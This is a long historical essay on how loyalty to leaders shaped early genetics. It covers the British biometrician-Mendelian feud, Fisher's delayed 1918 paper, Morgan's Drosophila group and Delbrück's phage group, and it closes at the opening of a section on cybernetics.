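Around 1900 most British researchers on heredity either took measurements or ran breeding experiments. Karl Pearson, a mathematician at University College London, and the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon, who left the same college for a chair at Oxford in 1899, led the biometricians, who took measurements. They studied traits that vary by small degrees, such as human height or the proportions of a crab's shell, and used Francis Galton's statistical ideas of correlation and regression to calculate how closely relatives resemble each other. They thought evolution was gradual and acted on these small differences.

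The Mendelians, among them the Cambridge zoologist William Bateson and his colleagues Edith Saunders and Reginald Punnett, crossed plants or animals that differed in a clear-cut way and counted the kinds of offspring. Bateson had argued since 1894 that evolution could proceed by jumps. In 1900 researchers on the Continent drew attention to Gregor Mendel's neglected paper on peas, and Bateson took his theory of heredity from it. In modern terms, each plant has two copies of a gene and passes on one at random. If a breeder crosses pure round-seeded peas with pure wrinkled ones, all the offspring have round seeds, because the round form of the gene is dominant. When those offspring breed with each other, about a quarter of the next generation get two copies of the wrinkled form, so round seeds outnumber wrinkled ones by about three to one.

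Mendel's theory is compatible with smooth variation, since many genes with small effects can produce it together. British researchers argued over this for most of two decades before R. A. Fisher worked it out fully in 1918.

The quarrel was partly personal. Davis (2022), in *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics*, describes how Bateson and Weldon became friends as Cambridge students and argued happily by letter for years. In 1888 Weldon ended a letter by asking when Bateson was coming to crush him. The friendship soured after Weldon criticised Bateson's book in *Nature* in 1894, and the next year they argued in print about the ancestry of garden cinerarias. Weldon and Pearson were professors, while Cambridge passed Bateson over for promotion for more than a decade.

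Both sides admired Galton, so trust in him could not settle their dispute. They also disagreed about what training qualified someone to judge. Bateson wrote in 1902 that he admired the genius of Galton and Pearson as much as anyone, but regretted that neither had trained as a naturalist. Pearson told Bateson the same year that only someone with mathematical training could follow the biometricians' work, and that a future biologist with that training would have to judge it. A young zoologist in 1902 could hardly assess both schools, and so had to take at least one on trust.

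### The homotyposis paper

The best-documented fight over refereeing concerned Pearson's paper on homotyposis, which did not depend on Mendel's work. The repeated parts of one organism, such as the leaves of a tree or the scales of a fish, are alike but not identical. Pearson called these parts homotypes and the principle connecting them homotyposis. He regarded eggs and sperm as homotypes too, so he thought heredity might be a special case of homotyposis, with brothers resembling each other for the same reason as two leaves from one tree.

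Pearson sent the paper to the Royal Society on 6 October 1900 and presented it at a meeting on 15 November. Martins, in *Karl Pearson, William Bateson e a controvérsia da homotipose*, used unpublished letters to reconstruct what followed. Bateson was in the audience, and the Society made him a referee. His report (1900) is dated the day of the meeting. He advised against publishing the paper in its present form. He found the subject highly interesting, but thought it a fallacy to treat the average correlation between homotypes as a quantity that exists in nature and can be determined. Because he could not explain the difficulty briefly, he enclosed a longer manuscript and left the committee free to show it to Pearson or anyone else.

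George Darwin, a mathematician and astronomer and a son of Charles Darwin, wrote the other surviving referee's report in December 1900. It is friendlier and recommends publishing the paper in full. But Darwin was startled to see Pearson give the means of very divergent results to four decimal places, and he wanted a more prominent justification for grouping such results together. This seems close to Bateson's objection, since an average over very different plants may depend mostly on which plants Pearson chose. Darwin thought Pearson could deal with the problem by explaining himself better, while Bateson thought it ruined the argument.

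Pearson was angrier about the handling of Bateson's enclosed criticism than about the verdict. According to Martins, Bateson gave the criticism to the other referees before he had received Pearson's full paper, though Pearson later recalled that Bateson had read the paper as a referee. In December Michael Foster, the Society's secretary, had a colleague ask Bateson whether he wanted the criticism treated as a paper, and Bateson replied that he wanted it published. Foster then printed it and sent it to the Fellows before they could study the paper Bateson was criticising.

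Bateson sent Pearson the proofs on 16 February 1901. Pearson replied the next day that this was a very unfortunate precedent. He complained to Weldon that he could no longer clear up an obscure passage without people saying he had changed it because of Bateson, but he also said, with some satisfaction, that the enemy was now in their hands. Bateson apologised and offered to withdraw. The Society told him there was no need, because it would wait until Pearson's paper was out. That paper appeared in the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1901.

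Bateson helped to drive Pearson away from the journal, though he did not keep him out of it. Pearson wrote in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that Foster's refusal to see anything wrong led the biometricians to found their own journal, *Biometrika*. The grievance was real but not the only cause. The reception of Weldon's earlier work on crabs also rankled, and Weldon had already asked Pearson whether starting a journal would be hopelessly expensive, because most biologists still thought that numbers meant nothing in nature. Soon after the homotyposis affair, the Society's Council asked Pearson to keep mathematics apart from biology in future papers. He thought this impossible because he had to work out new statistics as biological problems required them.

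The first issue of *Biometrika* came out in October 1901, with Pearson, Weldon and the American zoologist Charles Davenport as editors and Galton as consulting editor. The biometricians could now publish without asking Bateson or Foster, and very little restrained the journal's editors. In January 1902 Weldon used it to attack Mendel's theory and Bateson's reading of it. Pearson offered Bateson 10 or 15 pages for a reply, or whatever suited him, but Bateson thought this far too little and wrote a book instead. Bateson and Punnett started the *Journal of Genetics* in 1911, after which each school had a journal controlled by its own leaders.

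In the letter making that offer, which Martins quotes, Pearson was answering Bateson's appeal to consider Mendel on the merits. He wrote that he was prepared to hear both sides of the scientific question, but that Weldon was his closest friend, and that he would do for such a friend anything one human being could do for another. Martins concludes that Pearson backed Weldon for personal reasons. Pearson also had scientific reasons, because Mendel's sharp categories seemed to leave out most of the variation he had spent a decade measuring. But the letter suggests that evidence about peas would not easily have changed his public position.

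### What referees could judge

Other Royal Society reports from these years show the same difficulty, less dramatically. When Pearson tried in 1903 to work out the mathematical consequences of Mendel's laws, the Society asked two mathematicians to referee the paper. MacMahon (*Referee's report by Percy Alexander MacMahon*, 1903) saw familiar methods applied to doubtful physiological assumptions, and wanted the paper published somewhere other than the *Philosophical Transactions*. Mathews (*Referee's report by George Ballard Mathews*, 1903) thought the mathematics followed from the assumptions but did not feel able to criticise the biology. He recommended publication anyway, partly because the Society had already accepted other papers in the same series. Pearson's earlier acceptances thus helped a paper that Mathews could only half assess, a small example of the Matthew effect.

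William Thomas Blanford (1902) admitted in his referee's report that another of Pearson's papers had left him more puzzled than enlightened, and the Society published that one too. Referees could catch a badly presented table or a slip in the algebra, but the dispute was over whether the algebra described living things, and few referees knew enough mathematics and biology to judge that.

Referees did not simply favour their own side. In October 1904, less than two months after a bitter public clash with Bateson, Weldon refereed a large batch of work by Bateson, Saunders, Punnett and two of their allies. He recommended it for the Society's *Proceedings* in his referee's report (Weldon, 1904), and did the same in a letter of 9 October about the part by Bateson, Saunders and Punnett. Galton had given the same advice in August. In *Referee's report by Francis Galton* (1904), he also complained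 that the work was carelessly written and burdened the reader unnecessarily, and he preferred to remain anonymous to its authors. The *Proceedings* did not print the work in the end, although both biometricians had recommended it.

### Darbishire's mice

Kuhn described competing schools as seldom producing an experiment that both would accept. The British schools came close with an experiment on mice. In 1902 A. D. Darbishire, who had studied zoology under Weldon at Oxford, began crossing albino mice with Japanese waltzing mice, a breed that runs in circles. Weldon supervised the experiment, and his side expected it to count against Mendel. Mendel's theory predicted that albinism would disappear in the first generation and return in about a quarter of the second.

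In *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry*, Shan traces Darbishire's views through his four reports. In the first, Darbishire argued that Mendel's rule of dominance failed for the first generation. In the second, he allowed that some results might fit some form of Mendelian theory, but he did not accept them as proof, because human eye colour gave similar results and he believed Mendel's laws did not apply to it. In the third, he reported that the recessive mice bred from hybrids differed in some respects from the original pure recessives, whereas he thought Mendel's theory required them to be identical. The fourth, in 1904, was a detailed summary that drew no general conclusion about Mendel.

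Darbishire then presented the work at the British Association's meeting in Cambridge in August 1904. Bateson, president of the zoological section, had attacked statistical methods in the study of heredity in his address the day before. Saunders reported Mendelian results for garden stocks and Charles Hurst for rabbits. Darbishire, speaking between them, said that some of his results seemed to confirm the Mendelian interpretation. Weldon replied that, until there were better experiments, it was safer to use Galton's and Pearson's plain descriptions than a mechanism in the germ cells that nobody could demonstrate. Bateson answered that only Mendel's hypothesis brought together many facts that had seemed incoherent. Pearson proposed a three-year truce, because only investigation could settle the question.

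Punnett later remembered the day as a complete victory for Bateson. Pearson remembered Bateson holding up volumes of *Biometrika* as proof of the biometricians' folly and refusing the truce. Both men were partisans, and Shan notes that the standard histories of the 1970s may draw heavily on Punnett's memoir. The report printed at the time ends more mildly, with the chairman saying that the debate had been of much value.

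Darbishire's change of position is the main evidence for an attractive theory of how the dispute ended, which the sociologist Kyung-Man Kim put forward in *Explaining Scientific Consensus* (1994). Kim separated the leaders of each school from "paradigm articulators", researchers who extended a leader's theory but were not supposed to question it. He counted Darbishire and the statistician Udny Yule among the articulators around Pearson and Weldon. The leaders did not convert each other. Kim argued that the dispute ended when paradigm articulators changed their minds in response to evidence, and his chapter on the mouse controversy is about the "conversion" of three of them.

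Darbishire had strong social reasons to find against Mendel, since his teacher had designed the test and hoped for that result. His report in Mendel's favour was therefore more informative than another endorsement from Bateson's group would have been. In Goldman's terms, it was agreement from somebody who might well have disagreed. Darbishire could also produce his own evidence instead of relying on either side's reputation, because mice breed quickly and albinos are easy to count.

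In papers of 1905 and 1906, Darbishire argued that both theories were true of different things. Mendelism described how individual organisms inherit, and biometry described what happens in large populations. "Conversion" is therefore too strong a word for what he did. In a fable about the Cambridge meeting, he cast himself as a young man who says that both parties may be right and pleases neither. The philosopher Rachel Ankeny, whom Shan quotes, thinks it a mistake to say either that Darbishire became a Mendelian or that he remained a biometrician.

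The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Barry Barnes had given a very different explanation in 1975, arguing that nobody could account for the controversy without social factors. On their view, biometry suited a professional middle class that hoped for gradual reform under expert guidance, including eugenics, the attempt to improve human populations by influencing who has children. Bateson's hostility to eugenics, Barnes suggested, reflected an older order that favoured "land rather than manufacture, the country rather than the city". Olby (1989), in *The Dimensions of Scientific Controversy*, objected that Bateson owned no land, was agnostic and disagreed with the old academic elite about degrees for women. Olby also doubted that the account explained why Weldon opposed Bateson, even if it explained why Pearson did.

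Weldon is an awkward case for an explanation based on class or politics, because he and Bateson had attended the same university and been close friends. So is Yule, who had worked for Pearson for six years and still found merit in Mendel. MacKenzie's later emphasis on skills is easier to defend. He argued that the technical judgements on each side partly reflected the interests of groups trained in different techniques, and the referees' reports fit this well. A researcher who had spent years learning to calculate correlations had an obvious stake in correlation remaining useful. This could keep people in a school even if they didn't disagree with the other side about class or politics.

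Shan has a more basic objection to Kim as well as to MacKenzie and Barnes. Describing the dispute as one between two camps hides how much people differed within each camp. Even Weldon and Pearson differed. Pearson held that science describes and does not explain, while Weldon was writing a book, *Theory of Inheritance*, that tried to combine Galton's statistics with the study of germ cells and to reconcile Galton with Mendel. Outside Britain, researchers in the Netherlands, Germany, Austria, Denmark and the United States developed Mendel's ideas in several directions, and many of them followed neither British leader. Shan concludes that neither school had a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, and that the field was pre-paradigmatic until classical genetics took shape in the 1910s.

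This is probably the better picture of what people believed. Socially, though, there were two camps, with separate journals, students and friendships, and the leaders' quarrel took up effort that people with mixed views could have used. Weldon worked himself to exhaustion on his book, refusing a holiday while the question was unsettled, and died of pneumonia in April 1906 at 46. Nobody published the manuscript. *'Almost nothing is firmly established'* summarises the argument of the historian Gregory Radick, who thinks that Weldon's death allowed Bateson's simpler view of heredity to prevail over a more contextual one. If he is right, evidence from mice and peas settled less of the dispute than Kim's account implies.

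### From Yule to Fisher

By the end of 1902, Yule, who had been Pearson's demonstrator until 1899, had published a way to reconcile the schools. He asked what would happen if the hybrids in a Mendelian cross went on breeding at random as a single population. *The History of the Panmictic Population Concept and Its Legacy* describes his result that, with complete dominance, the three-to-one ratio stays the same in every later generation. Yule concluded that Mendel's laws led to a special case of the biometricians' law of ancestral heredity. In his broad version of the law, knowing more about ancestors improves predictions about their offspring. He blamed much of the quarrel on misunderstanding and expected both approaches to become parts of one theory.

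Pearson tested the idea with his own model in 1904 and decided that it failed. The reason is easiest to see in the notation that Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*, use to explain Fisher's later work. Suppose a gene has two forms, A1 and A2, with frequencies p and q. Individuals with two copies of A1 have an average trait value of −a, those with two copies of A2 have a, and those with one of each have d. If d is zero, the two forms simply add up. If d equals a, A2 is completely dominant. Under random mating, the variance due to the gene, meaning the average squared deviation from the mean, splits into two parts:

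- additive variance, V_A = 2pq[a + d(p − q)]²
- dominance variance, V_D = (2pqd)²

The expected correlation between parent and child is half of V_A divided by the total variance. Pearson's model assumed complete dominance (d = a) and equally common forms of each gene (p = q = ½), which makes V_A a²/2 and V_D a²/4. If the environment has no effect, the correlation is (a²/4) ÷ (3a²/4), or one third. The biometricians had measured about 0.45 for human height, so Mendel seemed to be wrong. But without dominance, V_D is zero and the correlation is one half. Yule pointed out that relaxing Pearson's assumptions removed the conflict.

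By 1910, two plant geneticists, Herman Nilsson-Ehle in Sweden and Edward East in the United States, had tested the idea that several genes can together produce a smoothly varying trait. That year the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg published a mathematical treatment similar in many ways to Fisher's later one, though Fisher did not know of Weinberg's papers.

Fisher showed how to add up the contributions of many genes and derived the expected correlations between many kinds of relatives, allowing for the tendency of tall people to marry each other. These correlations closely matched the pattern that Galton and Pearson had measured, so the biometricians' data were consistent with Mendelian inheritance. Brothers and sisters resemble each other more than parents and children do. Fisher attributed this to dominance, but later work attributes most of the difference to siblings growing up in the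 same environment.

Fisher was a schoolmaster in his twenties when he submitted the paper to the Royal Society in 1916. The Society sent it to one leading figure from each school, Pearson and Punnett. In their 1916 reports, both advised against publishing it in either of the Society's journals. The historian Bernard Norton and Pearson's son Egon printed the reports in *A note on the background to, and refereeing of, R. A. Fisher's 1918 paper* (1976), and Davis quotes from them. Punnett thought this kind of work did not affect biologists much at present, and compared it to problems about "weightless elephants upon frictionless surfaces". Pearson, who said he was overburdened with other work, thought the decision should depend on whether Mendelians found that the hypotheses agreed with observation and were likely to accept them.

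Pearson left the biology to the Mendelians, while the Mendelian referee saw little in the mathematics for biologists. The objections Davis quotes are about relevance and interest, not mistakes. Fisher's paper belonged to both schools, but neither referee seems to have thought his own school needed it. Using a referee from each school, though it looks fair, might have worked only for a paper that belonged to one of them.

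Fisher withdrew the paper, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh published it in October 1918, partly at his expense. Refereeing therefore accounted for about two of the sixteen years between Yule's paper and Fisher's. Some of the remaining delay was ordinary scientific work, since Yule in 1902 had neither the plant experiments nor a full theory of many genes. But by 1910 Weinberg had most of the mathematics, and Pearson had the data and the skill to correct his own model. Davis argues that the feud stalled progress. A more cautious estimate is that loyalty to the leaders delayed British genetics by several years, mainly because people in each school had little reason to learn the other's methods.

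Fisher could get round the leaders because he could publish elsewhere. Pearson rejected another of his papers in 1920, and Fisher gave up on *Biometrika* for good. Aldrich (2019), in *The Statistician and “the Stats”*, explains that Fisher had no one to appeal to, because the journal was Pearson's own and not a society's. But Leonard Darwin, another of Charles Darwin's sons, encouraged Fisher and used his connections to find other journals. Yule wrote a strongly favourable report on Fisher's next major paper for the Royal Society. Without support like Darwin's, a schoolmaster with the same ideas might have disappeared from the field.

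The longer-lasting harm was to research priorities. According to *Beyond Mendel* (2026), the focus on discrete Mendelian characters largely displaced the concepts of continuous variation that Galton and Pearson had developed. Davis adds that American medical genetics concentrated for decades on single-gene disorders. Both complaints are plausible, but single genes were much easier to study, and geneticists might have started with them even if Bateson and Weldon had remained friends.

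### Bateson and the chromosomes

Bateson had great authority among British geneticists because he had been right about Mendel when most senior biologists were doubtful or uninterested. He was then wrong for many years about where genes are. In 1904 he and Punnett noticed that some characters in sweet peas tend to be inherited together, which Mendel's rules did not predict. The American geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan later explained such cases by supposing that the genes lie on the same chromosome, a thread-like body in the cell nucleus. Bateson preferred his own "reduplication" hypothesis, in which germ cells with certain combinations of genes multiply more than the others, making those combinations more common among the offspring.

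Reduplication could fit many of the observed ratios because one could choose how many extra divisions to assume, but nobody had seen these divisions. Bateson also found it hard to believe that specks of matter which looked so alike under a microscope could determine an organism's features. In 1970 the historian William Coleman linked this resistance to a conservative style of thought. A simpler explanation is that Bateson knew little about cell biology and had built his career on breeding experiments. Biometricians had objected to Mendel's unseen mechanism in the germ cells, and Bateson now made a similar objection to Morgan's, although chromosomes were visible under a microscope.

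It is difficult to say how many British geneticists held back from accepting the chromosome theory because of Bateson. Punnett put his name to reduplication, the rival hypothesis, although he seems to have been reluctant to promote it. He held the Cambridge chair of genetics from 1912, and Bateson directed the John Innes Horticultural Institution, so the two men who had published the hypothesis held two of the most influential posts in the subject. Bateson publicly accepted the main connection between chromosomes and heredity only at the end of 1921, after he had visited Morgan's laboratory in New York and seen the evidence, and he kept some doubts until he died in 1926. His resistance did not stop chromosome research as a whole, because Morgan's group had its own university, money and flies and did not need his approval.

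## American genetics: the fly group and the phage group

Morgan had doubted the chromosome theory himself. In 1910 he was a zoologist at Columbia University, breeding the fruit fly *Drosophila* to study evolution. He hoped intense selection would push the flies into a period of rapid mutation, as Kohler (1999) explains in *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, a summary of his book *Lords of the Fly*. After about two years without success, Morgan noticed a few odd flies, including one with white eyes instead of red. White eyes appeared only in males and returned in Mendelian proportions, which forced Morgan to admit that genes sit on particular chromosomes, eleven years before Bateson did.

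### The fly room

Morgan recruited three Columbia students, Alfred Sturtevant, Calvin Bridges and Hermann Muller. *Fruit fly central* (2020) describes six or seven people crammed into one laboratory room, where they also prepared the flies' banana mash and only Morgan was allowed to eat a banana. He had few other privileges. According to Kohler, Morgan never tried to direct the group's research, and as the work became more technical he relied on the students to help design his own experiments.

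The students were also quicker to abandon a scheme that was not working. Morgan's group had first sorted mutants by the organ affected and written a formula for each one, but every new mutant could force them to revise all the formulas. Sturtevant found a better method while still an undergraduate. Genes on the same chromosome usually pass to offspring together, but paired chromosomes sometimes exchange segments, and an exchange is more likely to separate two genes that lie far apart. Sturtevant realised that he could use how often two genes were separated to measure the distance between them.

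In Sturtevant's 1913 paper, the genes for white eyes and vermilion eyes separated in about 30 per cent of the flies he counted, and those for vermilion eyes and miniature wings separated in 3 per cent. If the three genes lie along a line in that order, the genes for white eyes and miniature wings should separate in about 33 per cent of flies. He observed about 34 per cent.

Every new gene had to fit the distances already on the map, so mapping the next one was likely to expose a mistake by anyone, including Morgan. Results were also easy to check. *Developmental genetics with model organisms* gives the fly's generation time as 10 to 14 days, so a student with some milk bottles and bananas could repeat a professor's cross in a few weeks.

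Shared material can spread a shared error, though. Wild flies carry many hidden mutations, and early crosses often failed to give the ratios that theory predicted. Bridges spent about a decade piecing together chromosomes from many flies to make "standard" stocks that gave clean results. Kohler points out that this built Mendelian theory into the instrument that tested it. The worry is fair, but it probably doesn't invalidate the results. A breeder can remove genes that interfere with a cross, but it would be much harder to accidentally select flies that made the distances along a whole chromosome add up. Geneticists who worked with maize also arrived at linear maps.

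### Stocks, newsletters and credit

The group posted mutant flies free to any qualified researcher who asked, including mutants it was still working on. A stock is a living culture that a laboratory can copy indefinitely, as *Living collections* explains, so donors could share one without losing it. Kohler pieced together the rules of this exchange from letters. Recipients had to tell the donor what experiments they planned, ask before using a special stock that someone had built, and be willing to return the favour. They could not reserve a problem. When the geneticist Curt Stern asked the group to leave him one that both had begun, Sturtevant answered that nobody had copyright on any problem.

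Morgan told his patron that he disliked secrecy but claimed no special virtue for his openness, since "Drosophila is like the air we breathe". Mapping experiments kept producing new mutants, which then needed mapping, so there was always more to do than a few people could manage. Kohler thinks this abundance made generosity sensible. He contrasts it with the search for a new vitamin or hormone, where only one group can win and people keep secrets. Sharing flies also helped the group make its case. Mapping was controversial for its first decade, and results that appeared only at Columbia would have convinced few people, but sceptics elsewhere could order Columbia's flies and try the experiments themselves.

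Geneticists later put some of these informal exchanges in print. From 1929 Rollins Emerson at Cornell circulated a newsletter among maize geneticists, and in 1934 Bridges and Milislav Demerec started the *Drosophila Information Service*. Both printed lists of stocks, descriptions of new mutants, unpublished data and tips on technique. No referees read the notes, and readers were supposed to get a contributor's consent before using them in a publication. Geneticists still published finished research in journals. A reader who doubted a note could often send for the stock it described, a check that most informal writing lacks.

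The group gave credit to whoever first made an idea work in an experiment, even if someone else had suggested it. Its members talked all day in the same room, so they could see who had done an experiment but could not be sure who had thought of it first. The rule probably also limited deference, since a quick talker could not build a reputation on suggestions alone. But it was hard on Muller, who saw the consequences of ideas very quickly and preferred large experiments that took years to prepare. He came to believe that many of the group's best ideas had been his and that Morgan had invented the rule to deny him credit. *Technology in scientific practice* recounts that Muller left Columbia in 1915. He later won a Nobel Prize for producing mutations with X-rays.

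Kohler describes the fly group as remarkably free of fights over credit, but this is true mainly of the people who stayed. Its members were also not fully equal, since Morgan alone controlled the Carnegie Institution grant that paid Sturtevant and Bridges, neither of whom held an academic post at Columbia. No group of similar size and talent challenged the fly group for almost 25 years.

The focus on mapping also left other subjects neglected. Many biologists thought the fly group gave up too much by setting aside development and evolution to study how chromosomes pass on genes. The genetics of fly development did not become a large field until the 1970s and 1980s, as one would expect if the group's success had drawn researchers away from the topic. But biologists in 1915 had few ways of finding out what a gene does in an embryo, so it may simply have been sensible to study inheritance first.

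### From flies to phage

The fly group led indirectly to the second case. Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist, came to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 to learn fly genetics from Morgan's group, which had moved there in 1928. He found the jargon too difficult, according to Hayes (1993) in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*. Then Emory Ellis, a Caltech researcher, showed him bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. About half an hour after one phage enters a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new phages. On a plate covered with bacteria, each phage leaves a clear spot called a plaque, so an experimenter can count the invisible viruses by counting plaques. *Bacteriophage titering by optical density means* quotes the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who thought in 1963 that this method had probably done more than anything else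 to make phage research possible.

At the end of 1940 Delbrück met Salvador Luria, an Italian refugee who worked on phage in New York, and in 1943 he invited the microbiologist Alfred Hershey to visit. The three men formed the centre of the phage group.

Luria and Delbrück's best-known joint work shows how the group settled an argument. A few bacteria survive exposure to phage, and biologists disagreed about whether contact with the virus made them resistant or chance mutations had already done so. Luria proposed growing many small cultures and counting the survivors in each. If contact causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving, and the counts should vary only as random samples do, with a variance about equal to the mean. If mutations arise during growth, the count depends on when they happen. Because bacteria double each generation, a mutant that appears ten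 generations before the test will have about a thousand descendants by then, while one that appears at the end will have none. A few cultures should therefore contain very large numbers of survivors, and the variance should far exceed the mean.

Luria wrote to Delbrück about the idea, and two weeks later Delbrück sent back a mathematical theory. The counts varied far too much for contact to explain them. The choice of bacterium was partly lucky. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that another strain might have given results harder to interpret, given what biologists now know about how bacteria resist phages.

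Until 1944 most laboratories used phages and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, so researchers could hardly compare results. Delbrück negotiated what the group called the phage treaty, an agreement to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, that all infect one strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. Researchers who followed the treaty deferred on method, and they relied less on each other's word because they could now repeat each other's experiments.

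In 1945 Delbrück started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Applicants had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers. The course ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 people. Of the roughly 130 who took it in the first ten years, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists. Only eight people came to the first phage meeting, in 1947. According to Matthew Cobb (2013), 272 scientists attended the laboratory's symposium on viruses in June 1953.

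*The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972) uses the phage group to develop an account of how research networks grow into specialities. It follows four kinds of tie between scientists: serious discussion of current research, co-authorship, the training of students, and work in the same laboratory. According to *Social Research Glossary* (Harvey, 2012), Mullins found that more than 40 per cent of the members were physicists, and that turnover was high, with even most of the earliest members leaving. He also found that at any one time the network consisted largely of pairs and trios who worked together, with few larger groups.

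This does not look like a group centered on one man. But Harvey objects that people identified and named the group only in retrospect, and that Mullins relied mainly on secondary sources and did not examine what its members believed. Ties of this sort show who worked with whom but cannot show whose opinion people cared about. The members' own recollections are fairly clear on that point.

### What would Max think?

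When people told Delbrück about a new result, he often replied that he didn't believe a word of it. He told more than one lecturer that theirs was the worst seminar he had ever heard. One of them, George Streisinger, nevertheless wrote that many people felt great love and admiration for Delbrück. A friend whom Hayes quotes said that "What will Max think of it?" had become the central question for molecular biologists.

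Hayes, who admired Delbrück, says that he was often wrong in his scientific judgement but always the first to admit it. Delbrück's harshness was useful because he applied it to friends as well as strangers, and because experimenters could answer it with new results. Phage experiments take a day or so and cost very little, so someone humiliated at a seminar could come back within the week with more data. Delbrück also had specialists review each other's work outside the journals. He once took everyone with unwritten papers to Caltech's marine station for three days, where they harshly criticised one another's drafts until each had finished a paper.

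Delbrück was drawn into biology by an idea that turned out to be wrong. The physicist Niels Bohr had suggested to him that it might be impossible to describe a living organism completely in terms of atoms, much as light cannot be described as both a wave and a particle at once. Delbrück hoped that phage would reveal such a paradox, and he still thought it possible in 1949. Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* made the hope famous and drew physicists into the field. James Watson, a biologist, said he came mainly because of the legendary figure of Delbrück in that book. The paradox never appeared, and biology turned out not to need new laws of physics. The mistake did little damage, because testing the idea required the same careful experiments on how viruses reproduce that a sceptic would have wanted. Followers can apparently benefit from a leader's mistaken theory if it leads them to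 work on a good problem.

Delbrück did not control the money or the jobs either. The Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary for part of the 1940s, and *The paradox of the phage group* (2010) describes how health charities helped support phage work at Caltech. Luria and Hershey had their own posts, as did sympathetic researchers in Paris, Geneva and Copenhagen.

### Lysogeny

The group could correct Delbrück by experiment only about the behaviour of the viruses it studied. In lysogeny, a phage does not kill the bacterium straight away. It lies dormant in the cell and passes to the cell's descendants, and occasionally it becomes active and bursts one of them. Jules Bordet in Brussels and Eugène and Elisabeth Wollman in Paris had studied lysogeny between the wars, but Delbrück long dismissed it and suspected that stray phages had contaminated the cultures. The treaty made it easy for his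 colleagues to check him on most subjects but very hard on lysogeny, because all seven of its phages kill the bacteria in which they multiply, so his colleagues saw nothing in their experiments to contradict him.

André Lwoff, who ran a department at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, met the phage group at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946 and came away enthusiastic. He began work on lysogeny in about 1949. Lwoff and Antoinette Gutmann put single bacteria from a lysogenic strain into tiny drops of liquid and watched them under a microscope. The cells divided again and again without any phage appearing in the liquid, but when a cell burst, phage appeared. Contamination could not easily explain this, since there had been no free virus in the liquid. In 1950 Lwoff and his colleagues found that ultraviolet light made almost all the bacteria in a culture burst and release phage, so other laboratories could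 now produce on demand an effect that had been elusive.

Delbrück conceded quickly, and in 1951 he and the physicist Jean Weigle published a paper on bacteria that carry a dormant phage. The American group had probably lost several years, but work on the subject had continued in Paris, where Lwoff had his own laboratory and did not need Delbrück's permission to do it.

### Avery's evidence for DNA

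Historians disagree more about how the group treated Oswald Avery. In 1944 Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, at the Rockefeller Institute in New York, reported that an extract from one type of pneumonia bacterium could permanently give another type the first type's outer coat. They had good chemical evidence that the active substance was DNA, which suggested genes might be made of it.

Delbrück and Luria knew of Avery's work well before it was published. Both visited him, and in 1943 Avery's brother, a colleague of Delbrück's at Vanderbilt University, showed Delbrück a long letter about it. But the group did little with the result until one of its own members reached the same conclusion. In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the DNA of phages with radioactive phosphorus and the protein with radioactive sulphur. They found that the DNA entered the bacteria while most of the protein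 stayed outside. Hayes considers this experiment less rigorous than Avery's.

Luria gave the best evidence that the group's outlook was to blame. He later said that he and Delbrück had not been thinking biochemically and had been "reacting negatively to biochemistry", probably in part unconsciously. They did not think it mattered much whether genes were protein or nucleic acid, as long as they behaved as genes must. Delbrück had never learned chemistry as a student. The group kept asking what he would think, so a question he found uninteresting had little chance of attracting people.

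Doubt was also reasonable. Hayes points out that the effect seemed to involve only one trait in one species, and that bacterial genetics hardly existed. Most chemists thought DNA was a monotonous repetition of four units, too simple to carry complex information, and nobody could yet rule out that traces of protein were responsible. Stent, who had belonged to the group, argued in 1972 that the discovery had been premature because no simple chain of reasoning connected it to what geneticists then accepted.

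The historian Ute Deichmann disagreed in 2004. She found that many scientists had appreciated Avery's result straight away and begun new research because of it. Erwin Chargaff turned his laboratory to the chemistry of nucleic acids, and Joshua Lederberg took up bacterial genetics. Alfred Mirsky, one of the most prominent sceptics, was a biochemist at Avery's institute, so dislike of biochemistry cannot explain all the resistance.

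Deichmann's evidence makes it hard to blame the phage group for holding back biology as a whole. It is more convincing to criticise the group's own priorities, since its members were unusually well placed to follow up Avery's work and for some years chose other problems. But they had begun to turn to DNA before 1952, since by 1950 Luria had arranged for his student Watson to go to Copenhagen to learn nucleic acid chemistry. When Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, Watson wrote to Delbrück about it before it was public, and Delbrück thought it obviously right.

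### Delbrück's second group

By then Delbrück had switched to *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose tall stalks grow towards light, to study how living things turn a sensation into a response. He recruited mainly physicists, whereas the phage group had drawn about equally on the physical and biological sciences. He also ran a series of summer workshops at Cold Spring Harbor. The experiments were slower than those with phage. The fungus takes several months to complete a sexual cycle, and its genetics remained poorly developed for many years.

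Nearly three decades later, the group had made no major breakthrough on the basic mechanism. A colleague told Hayes that the group had neglected genetics and biochemistry in the early years and had produced many models without strong experimental support. The comparison with phage is imperfect, because sensation is a harder problem and researchers using other organisms had not solved it either. Still, Delbrück had the same gifts and by then a far greater reputation, so the phage group probably owed a good deal of its success to the choice of phage. No other member of the phage group had moved to the fungus with him.

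## Cybernetics: the Macy conferences and the Ratio Club

In the spring of 1948 Delbrück attended a conference in New York on a subject that its members would soon call cybernetics. The mathematician John von Neumann had picked him, and the organisers expected him to become a regular, but he never went back. In the 1960s he told the historian Steve Heims that the meeting had been "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane".

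The central idea of cybernetics was feedback, in both machines and animals. A governor on a steam engine lets in less steam when the engine runs too fast and more when it runs too slowly. A warm-blooded animal keeps its temperature steady in a similar way. The neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch, in *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences*, described how researchers first applied the idea to engine governors, ships' steering engines and automatic gun-pointing machinery, and then to living things. Some hoped that the same theory would extend to minds and societies.

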